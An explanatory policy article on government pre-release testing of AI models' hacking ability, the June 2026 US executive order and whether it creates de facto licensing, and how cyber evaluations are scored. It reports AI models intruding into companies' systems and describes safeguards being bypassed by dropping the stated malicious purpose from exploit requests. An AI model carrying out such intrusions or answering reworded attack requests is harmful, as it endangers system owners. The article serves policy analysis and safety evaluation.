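# Government testing of AI cyber capability and the question of de facto licensing

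## How a capability test differs from a licence

In government testing of AI cyber capability, a public agency measures how well an advanced AI model can break into computer systems, often before its developer releases it. Britain and the United States both run such tests, and developers take part by agreement. In the United States, the legal character of this testing is disputed. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up voluntary tests and disclaims any licence for new models. Later that month the government halted Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, under a different law, and critics concluded that developers now effectively need official permission. Whether the critics are right depends on how a test differs from a licence, which can be hard to see from the outside.

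### Frontier models and hacking

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, points out that this benchmark moves, so a frontier model of one year may be ordinary the next. The June order has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which includes only frontier models whose cyber capability the director of the National Security Agency has found to be over a set threshold.

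Many attacks on computer systems start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. The attacker finds the flaw, writes an exploit (code that uses it) and works through the network towards data or controls. In early 2024 AI models helped modestly with this. The AI Safety Institute (2024), the British testing body now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to split an attack into tasks and compare models with experts on each. They concluded that there might be a limited number of tasks on which a model could make a novice more capable. In June 2026 the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described models that find previously unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with very little human input.

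Defenders need the same skills as attackers. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it, and a working exploit is good proof that the flaw is real. The model therefore helps whoever can use it, and delaying its release keeps it from both attackers and most defenders. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, and directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It is less clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute called the relative pace of offence and defence a key open question.

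### The agencies

Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls this a significant choice because it gives an intelligence agency a role that might have gone to a civilian one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of civilian federal networks.

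The other two are in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in June 2025. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements on pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments but still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It seems to have changed its name again since, judging by NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the documents of summer 2026 call it CAISI.

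The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which can require a government licence to give a technology to foreign persons, even inside the country. CAISI works through agreements with developers, while BIS can impose legal requirements, and both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer that gives CAISI a model to test is therefore dealing with a department that also has the power to restrict the model.

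### Measurement, licence and de facto permission

A capability test estimates what a model can do and leaves the decision about release to the developer. The British institute described its work this way in 2024, saying that it was not a regulator, did not aim to declare any system safe, and was not responsible for what developers chose to release. Test results can still affect a release. The UK government expects the institute's findings to help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which would include postponing a launch because of a bad result.

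A licence is an official decision without which release is unlawful. It is also called a "permit" or "preclearance", but the label matters little in US law, because the *Administrative Procedure Act* counts an agency's approvals, certificates, registrations and any "other form of permission" as licences. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit more narrowly, as an administrative agency's grant of permission to do what a statute otherwise prohibits. A statute must give the agency this power, the agency must have discretion in using it, and the courts must be able to review the result. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal advisory body on such matters, defines a permit in nearly the same words.

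In a de facto permission regime, developers hold back a finished model until an official agrees to its release, as they would under licensing, but no law openly requires them to. This does not meet Biber and Ruhl's definition, because no statute prohibits the release or empowers an agency to allow it, and there may be no formal decision for a court to review.

Two claims about licensing seem to clash but can both be true, because the first concerns legal power and the second concerns practical effect. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence through the June order, since he invoked no statute and Congress had passed none for the purpose. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, holds that no single government step created a licensing regime but that the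 steps together amount to one. Likewise, the disclaimer in the June order settles the legal form of the tests but not their practical effect.

### The steps between a score and a licence

Between pure measurement and a licence lie several arrangements, each of which normally gives officials a firmer hold than the one before.

1. Published score. An agency tests a model that is already on the market and prints the result. The developer need do nothing.
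2. Voluntary pre-release test. The developer lends the agency an unreleased model, hears the findings and releases when it chooses.
3. Notice followed by a fixed wait. The developer tells the agency that a release is coming and holds the model back for a set number of days. It may then go ahead unless the government uses some other power to stop it.
4. Release on agreed conditions. Developer and officials settle who gets the model first, with which safeguards, and when wider release may follow.
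5. Licence. The developer may not release until an official says yes.

If an official does nothing, a release can go ahead under a score, a voluntary test or a fixed wait, but not under a licence. Biber and Ruhl draw the same distinction between two kinds of permit. An activity is "permitted until prohibited" under a general permit and "prohibited until permitted" under a specific one. The difference matters a good deal when the agency is short of staff or afraid of blame, because delaying a licence then does little harm to the agency and a lot to the developer.

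Release on agreed conditions can fall on either side of the line between a test and a licence, depending on what happens if officials don't respond. The developer can release the model if the conditions lapse on a set date, but must keep waiting if they last until officials are satisfied. The order of the steps is also only a rough guide to how tightly each one binds a developer, since a long wait required by statute binds more tightly than conditions the developer can drop at will.

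Biber and Ruhl also observe that some features of a permit system vary by degree, such as how much information the applicant must submit, how negotiable the terms are and how much discretion the agency has. Other features, such as access to the courts, are either present or absent. A voluntary scheme can therefore gradually take on most of the burdens of a specific permit without ever becoming subject to judicial review.

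### Five questions

Since the steps shade into one another, it is safer to ask how an arrangement works than what officials call it. Three questions decide whether a developer needs permission:

1. Legality: may the developer lawfully release without taking part?
2. Cost: what does refusal, or a high score, cost the developer through other government powers?
3. Clock: who ends the wait (the developer, the calendar or an official)?

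Two more show whether rules govern a permission regime, once there is one:

4. Criteria: can the developer know beforehand what will count against its model?
5. Contest: can the developer challenge a decision?

Whether a developer may legally release a model without a test is usually the easiest question, because the answer is in the statutes. In the United States, no federal test is required. Bills in Congress would make evaluation before release mandatory, but Tam reports in *United States* that they have not yet become law.

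Cost is harder to judge. It covers only what the government can do to a developer with powers it holds for other purposes, such as export controls, public contracts or investigations. Ropes & Gray warn that companies which stay out of the June framework may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. A customer's commercial preference for tested models does not count as a cost here, but an official's displeasure does if the government could back it with a contract decision or an export order. The cost may also come from the result, since a developer may join a test freely and then find that a high score leads to restrictions. A threat can work even if the government never carries it out. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks that US developers in the summer of 2026 were likely calculating that resisting would hurt them more than complying. That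 is an inference about motives, and outsiders can check it properly only when a developer refuses and the consequences are public.

A duty to take part in testing is different from a duty to obtain consent. A law might require developers to submit their models and wait 30 days, but let them release on day 31 whatever the testers think. Releasing a model without the test would be illegal, but developers wouldn't need anyone's permission.

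| Why the developer takes part | The developer or the calendar ends the wait | An official ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| By choice; refusal costs little | Measurement | Measurement with advice, which the developer may ignore |
| Refusal or a high score is costly through other powers | Notice under pressure | De facto permission |
| A statute requires it | Mandatory notice | Licence |

A test therefore amounts to a requirement for permission only if the developer has no real choice about taking part and an official decides when the wait ends. If the developer is under pressure to take part but officials don't control the date, the government gets information and time to prepare. An official who sets the date for a developer that is free to decline is making a request.

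The criteria and contest questions do not enter the table, and people often go wrong by putting them there. Secrecy is the usual example. The British institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results, and its tests were still measurements, because a developer that disliked the findings could release anyway. Publication does not turn a licence into something milder, either. As De Mooy notes, US export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption and performance figures for computing hardware. An exporter can look up where its product stands, and if the product is over a line that calls for a licence, it still needs the licence. (AI models have no comparable entry on the export-control list. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog recalls that BIS rescinded the rule that would have created one for model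 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in May 2025.)

Once developers do need consent, though, it matters a great deal whether they can learn the criteria and contest a decision. A developer that does not know the criteria cannot plan a launch or tell whether a rival got easier treatment. Without a written decision, it has nothing to appeal. De Mooy asks for a written explanation of each determination and an appeal to another government authority, which she describes as minimum rights that regulated companies have elsewhere. A statutory licence normally includes such rights, but the June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If the arrangement around it did work as a permission regime, developers would have less protection than under an explicit licensing system.

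### One release under two regimes

Alder, a hypothetical developer, finishes a model in January and plans to release it on 1 March. It gives government testers access on 1 February. The testers have the model attack a simulated company network, and by 20 February they find that it can get from an ordinary employee's account to full control of the network in six attempts out of ten. They report this to Alder, along with a way to get round the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the model for attacks.

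In the measurement version, Alder's engineers read the report and want two more weeks to repair the safeguards, so Alder decides to postpone the release and launches the model on 15 March. No law required it to take part in the test. A rival declined the same test in the autumn, launched on schedule, and kept its government contracts and its freedom to export. Alder never learns exactly how the testers scored the model, which is annoying but doesn't give anyone the power to block the release.

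In the permission version, the model, the tests and the score are the same. On 25 February an official telephones Alder and asks it to limit the release to twenty organisations until the agency is comfortable. Again, no law requires Alder to agree. But the previous autumn a rival launched despite a similar objection, and within ten days an export-control order took its model off the market. Alder's lawyers advise waiting, and 1 March passes without a public release. In mid-April the agency emails to say it has no further concerns, and Alder opens the model to the public that afternoon. Release was lawful throughout, but Alder risked losing the product if it refused, and an official ended the wait, so this is de facto permission. The regime also lacked rules, because Alder did not know the criteria and the telephone call gave it no decision to contest.

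Small changes to the second story would change where it falls in the table. Suppose the official had asked for only 30 days, and earlier developers had released on day 31 without trouble. The wait would then have ended automatically after 30 days, and Alder would have been under pressure to give notice but would not have needed consent. Suppose instead that the agency had published its criteria and set up an appeals panel, but had kept the final decision and the option of using the export order. The rules would have been better, but Alder would still have needed permission.

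In both versions, a newspaper reader would have seen a test, a worrying score and a launch some weeks late. A delay is therefore weak evidence that developers need the government's permission to launch. So is a developer's statement that it was glad to cooperate, since Alder might have made one in either case. The rival's experience in the autumn is much better evidence, because it shows what happened to a developer that went ahead without the government's approval.

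## What the June 2026 order and the August framework provide

US government testing of unreleased models began almost two years before the June order. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

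The renaming in June 2025 changed the administration's rhetoric more than the center's work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the center kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, as Tom's Hardware noted, and in July the administration directed it, in the AI Action Plan, to lead national-security assessments of models.

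On 5 May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover testing before and after release. They also let developers hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Safeguards make a model refuse to carry out cyberattacks, so tests that leave them on may measure those refusals rather than the model's capability. Some of the center's 40-odd earlier assessments were of unreleased models.

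An agreement gives the testers access to a model but not the staff or computing power to test it properly. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that CAISI has far less of both than the big companies, though she thought the partnerships might help (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). CAISI had also just changed directors. Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns, whom the administration pushed out after four days, reportedly over his past at Anthropic.

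### The drafts

By May, Anthropic's Mythos model had led the White House to consider a more formal arrangement. Anthropic had announced the model in April, describing it as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity, and gave it only to selected organisations. CNN confirmed that the White House wanted experts to advise it on a possible review process for new models, but a spokesperson dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

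In late May the president was about to sign an executive order on AI, and AI executives had been invited to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he called off the signing after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. The president said he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text.

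The main change from the May draft was to the length of the government's early access. Lennett quotes the draft as allowing "up to 90 days", which the signed order cut to 30. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) gives the same two figures and calls the cut a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation camps. Industry had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). A figure of 14 days has also circulated, but none of these accounts includes it, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

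It is less certain whether any draft was mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* relays reports of an early, unsigned draft that would have made vetting compulsory, and adds that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan. CNN did not confirm that any draft was compulsory. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines, but the shelved draft, which the president nearly signed in May, was voluntary and already contained the clause disclaiming a licence.

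### Section 3(a): the benchmark and the threshold

The June order, Executive Order 14409, fills three pages of the Federal Register, and its rules on frontier models are all in section 3. This section gives the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through CISA's director) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. They must consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI already had agreements with developers and had carried out 40 assessments. The Congressional Research Service says the order leaves several things unclear, including who should do the technical work and with what resources.

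Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. The order does not give a figure for the threshold or list the tasks. Only cyber capability counts toward the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

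The sentence about the NSA director is ambiguous. Directly after the words about determining the threshold, it gives "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Read strictly, the director sets the threshold, and "the Federal Government", in the words of section 3(b), identifies which models are over it. Most readers take the director to do both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adopts this reading and objects to the arrangement because one official both writes the standard and applies it, and nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch an error.

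Developers are not entitled to learn how the assessment works. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and they decide what is appropriate. Some of this secrecy has a decent reason: a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. She expects companies that take part to learn their own scores, but warns that employees without a security clearance may not. The order also does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

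The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, differs slightly from the order on who assesses the models. It says industry "may assess" its models against the classified process. Under the order, the government assesses them, and a company could do so itself only if officials gave it the tasks.

### Section 3(b): three voluntary steps

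Section 3(b) tells officials to design "a voluntary framework with AI developers". The instruction binds officials, and the steps are things that developers "would be able to" do:

1. engage the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model, under protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, for up to 30 days;
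3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will have early access to the model.

In the White House text, the 30 days in the second step run "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many summaries instead place them before public release, including EDUCAUSE's and a Fortune report, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Just Security noticed the mistake early and remarked that this reading would require an odd understanding of "the public".

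The two readings give different dates for government access. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, plans to give a covered model to twenty banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, a month before any partner. If the 30 days ran before public release, the government would get the model on 1 November, after the partners had been using it for a month. The word "other" fits the earlier date because it implies that the government is the first of the trusted partners.

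The order therefore allows for three stages (government, partners, public) but limits the length of only the first. It sets no deadline for ending the partner stage and no terms for the release that follows. Just Security concludes from this that a model might stay indefinitely with the government and a few favoured companies. That could happen only with the developer's agreement, because nothing in section 3 stops Alder from cutting the partner stage to a day or leaving it out.

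The order also sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered, which must happen before the 30 days can begin. It is hard to see how testers could decide this without using the model. A developer that came forward in June could in principle wait until August for a designation and only then begin its 30 days, though the agencies could also do all the testing within a single month. De Mooy lists when the 30 days start among the points left undefined, along with the grounds for an extension and the consequences when time runs out.

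The third step builds on what developers were already doing. According to A&O Shearman, Anthropic had released Mythos to roughly 50 organisations in April and, on the day the president signed the order, announced an expansion to about 200. The order adds a government role in choosing the recipients, but it does not define a trusted partner or set criteria for choosing one. A&O Shearman advises infrastructure companies to approach the responsible agencies early and position themselves for selection, which shows how much room there is for lobbying. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government might use such a role against companies in conflict with the administration.

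The order also does not require a developer to fix anything the testers find, wait for a report or change its plans after a designation. Nor does it state the purpose of the 30-day period, which the Congressional Research Service interprets as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. The Service warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

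### What section 3(c) disclaims, and what it leaves alone

Officials cite Section 3(c) when they deny having created a licence. It says that officials may not read section 3 as letting them set up a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" that developers must meet before they build, publish, release or distribute new AI models. The words "in this section" limit the clause to section 3, but summaries tend to describe it more broadly. *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), a law-firm article in National Law Review, describes an "explicit prohibition" on mandatory licensing that governs all of the order's provisions. The White House fact sheet omits the words "in this section".

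The clause is a rule for interpreting section 3, so an agency could not cite that section as its authority to require permits. It does not stop an agency from requiring them under another law. It also does not apply to the order's other sections, though none of those looks like a basis for licensing. The word "new" may narrow the clause further, since a model already on sale is arguably no longer new. An arrangement that developers join by agreement is not "mandatory", even if it is hard to refuse in practice.

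Under section 5(a), nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". That authority includes the Commerce Department's power to require export licences and the government's powers over its own contracts. An official could therefore restrict a model under export-control law while the NSA was testing it under section 3, without contradicting section 3(c) or any other part of the order. The order does not address whether the export statute supports such a restriction.

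Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its officials. A developer that believed it was facing a disguised licence therefore could not sue for breach of section 3(c). It could still sue under a statute that gave it a claim, because section 5(c) does not remove existing rights. Most modern executive orders end with clauses like this one, and there is no reason to think that anyone drafted it with AI developers in mind.

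If Just Security is right that the president could not have created a licence without a statute, the disclaimer in section 3(c) gives up a power he did not have. De Mooy still finds it useful as the administration's own standard, against which outsiders can judge its later actions. That use is political rather than legal, and it requires outsiders to know what the administration is doing, which was difficult after August.

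### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini's sources said that officials went through the document on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. She was not sure that the text was final, because her sources described a meeting about a current draft. CBS News (2026) later treated the framework as finalised in August.

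The White House did not publish the August framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three unnamed sources who said there was no plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would get the details. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so the White House chose to keep the framework secret. A White House official accepted this and told Axios that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the few people to comment under his own name, called the decision "baffling".

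Everything known about the document's contents comes from unnamed sources, nearly all of it through Axios. The accounts are consistent, but several may share sources, and no outsider can check them against the document. The reports below are credible, but a published text could still correct them.

By these accounts, a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks (Axios' *Scoop* has the fullest description). The sources said there was no clear definition of either the state of the art or a national-security risk. The order uses a different test, based only on a model's cyber capability. The two tests may fit together if companies use the loose description to decide when to come forward and the government then uses the classified threshold to decide whether the model is covered. But one source told Axios that the government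 in effect tells companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model and "you know what I mean".

The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is also new. Section 3 of the order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework leaves open models out and reportedly says expressly that nothing in it restricts them after release. A developer could then publish an open model with strong hacking ability without entering the process, while a rival with an equally capable closed model would be asked to submit it. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds alone, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. It may reflect a judgement that restricting American open models would mostly help Chinese ones, which were advancing quickly at the time, but the sources gave Axios no reason.

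Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This makes the test results more accurate, because later training can change what a model can do, but it leaves the developer less time to act on the findings. Under the order, trusted partners also get the model after the government and before the public. If a model is nearly ready for launch when it is submitted for testing, either the partner stage has to be very short or the launch has to wait.

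The framework gives more detail on security than the order does. The government would keep the models in high-security environments during the 30 days, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of access. Developers have good reason to want these protections, since an unreleased model is valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The reviewers would come from several parts of the administration, and at least some of the companies still did not know who the reviewers would be.

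The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, according to sources in a second Axios article, on incident reporting. The order had not asked for one. The omission became conspicuous over the summer, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July and Anthropic then disclosed three intrusions by its own models. Such incidents are direct evidence of what a model can do in a cyberattack, so a scheme for measuring cyber capability would seem an obvious place to report them.

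Even the companies involved in the process had limited access to the text. They received a draft and sent back corrections, but at the meeting in early August officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document. According to Axios, they were essentially relying on memory afterwards. Companies that the White House did not invite did not see the document. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models, which had been a source of information for the public.

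The framework remained unpublished through the autumn, and the Center for American Progress noted that several senators had written to ask for its contents. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models the framework covers, the companies that may see it and the position of foreign governments as unknown. No publication or amendment had come to light by early December, though the administration could have amended the framework without outsiders hearing of it. News coverage at that time concerned a separate accord that companies signed at the White House in September. Its signatories met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

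The June order stands as signed. On 29 September the president told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but that directive, Executive Order 14434, does not change earlier presidential actions (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

### The five questions, on the text alone

The answers below are based only on the text of Executive Order 14409, not on the reported framework or officials' actions toward particular models.

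| Question | Answer in the order | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Legality: may a developer release without taking part? | Yes | 3(b), 3(c) |
| Cost: what does refusal or a high score cost? | Nothing under the order, but other powers remain | 5(a) |
| Clock: who ends the wait? | The developer, through its own planned date | 3(b)(ii) |
| Criteria: can the developer know them beforehand? | Only if officials choose to share them | 3(a) |
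| Contest: can it challenge a decision? | The order provides no procedure and no enforceable right | 5(c) |

Based on these answers, the scheme is a measurement rather than a license, because participation is voluntary and the 30 days are counted back from a date the developer sets. The answers on criteria and contestability are poor, but they do not change this conclusion.

Whether refusing the tests would hurt a developer is the least certain point, because the text shows only that the order itself imposes no penalty. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Sanders's description fits the words of the order. Whether Thierer's is accurate depends on how officials use the powers that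 section 5(a) preserves. The government also wanted to use the same companies' models. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. A developer might reasonably wonder whether refusing the tests would affect a contract, and the order contains no assurance that it would not.

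The time limit also has a weakness, because the developer and the government are to choose the trusted partners together and the order has no rule for what happens if they disagree. An official could delay the partner stage by refusing to agree on the list, for as long as the developer stayed in the process. The order allows the developer to leave and release the model, but this helps only if the developer is confident that leaving is safe.

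## How a model's cyber capability is measured

Outsiders cannot examine the June order's classified benchmark, but UK AISI and CAISI have published cyber evaluations that show what such a test involves. UK AISI's best-known example is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network) in which testers see whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May the institute reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

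### Choosing the tasks

The narrowest tasks test a single skill. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The model earns partial credit for reaching the faulty code or crashing the program, and the most credit for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

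In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. Scoring is easy because the string is either right or wrong. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and attacks on websites. No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

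Narrow tasks are quick to run but leave out the sustained work of a real intrusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a longer test called The Last Ones, set in a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. To do this, it must map the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

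Because the steps form a chain, small gains in reliability at each step make a large difference to the chance of finishing. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed each one 96% of the time would finish the range in 27% of attempts, and a model that completed each one 98% of the time would finish in 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, so testers also report how far each attempt got. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

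### Tools, budget and safeguards

A language model only produces text, so to let it attack anything, testers connect it to a scaffold, software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the original evaluation on The Last Ones used a standard scaffold in which the model repeatedly reasons, acts and reads the result. The model worked from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools.

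Testers also set a budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. The institute expects a larger budget would have raised the score. Any score depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance through tools, prompts and budget.

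The right budget for a test depends on its purpose. A low, fixed budget suits tracking a trend because it makes models comparable over the years. An agency that wants to know whether a model is dangerous should spend roughly what a capable attacker would, and that amount changes as prices fall.

Testers must decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests, but left each model's trained refusals in place. The capability scores are therefore higher than an ordinary customer would likely get, but may still be somewhat below what the models could do without refusals.

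Tests with safeguards on measure how well a model's safeguards block misuse rather than its capability, and the results depend heavily on how requests are worded. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks without a stated malicious purpose, even though each task could run to 300 turns. Testing only the first set would have made the safeguards look much stronger than they were.

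### What ten attempts can show

The same model can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next, so testers repeat the run and report the share of successes. With ten attempts, luck has a large effect on that share. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how large. If *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs between the two values of

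(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives a centre of about 36% and a margin of 25 points on either side. The table applies it to published results on The Last Ones, including those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

| Model | Attempts completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
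| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). Better evidence is that the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, UK AISI's other range, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version never finished it.

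One success in ten attempts shows that a model can do a task, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. An attacker can also try again. Even at 11% per attempt, the bottom of the April interval, ten independent attempts would give roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one success, assuming nobody notices the failures. Ten failures in testing would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%.

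More runs would narrow the interval considerably, to 22–40% for 30 successes in 100 attempts. That might matter when a model is so close to a threshold that luck could put it on either side. But the interval covers only chance variation between runs on one simulated network. Repeated runs of The Last Ones won't show testers how the model would do on a network with a different design, and in May UK AISI had only two simulated networks.

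### Time horizons

Ranges don't track progress well over several years, because early models fail them completely and later ones finish them. UK AISI therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%.

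The institute first assigns each of its narrow tasks the time an expert would need to complete it. It then runs the models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, calculates how often they succeed at tasks of different lengths, and estimates the length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. This is the time an expert would need for such a task, not the time the model spends on it.

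UK AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth would bring the horizon to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends, and the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

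The February estimate seems fairly robust. Dropping any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The results of METR, a research non-profit that measures horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

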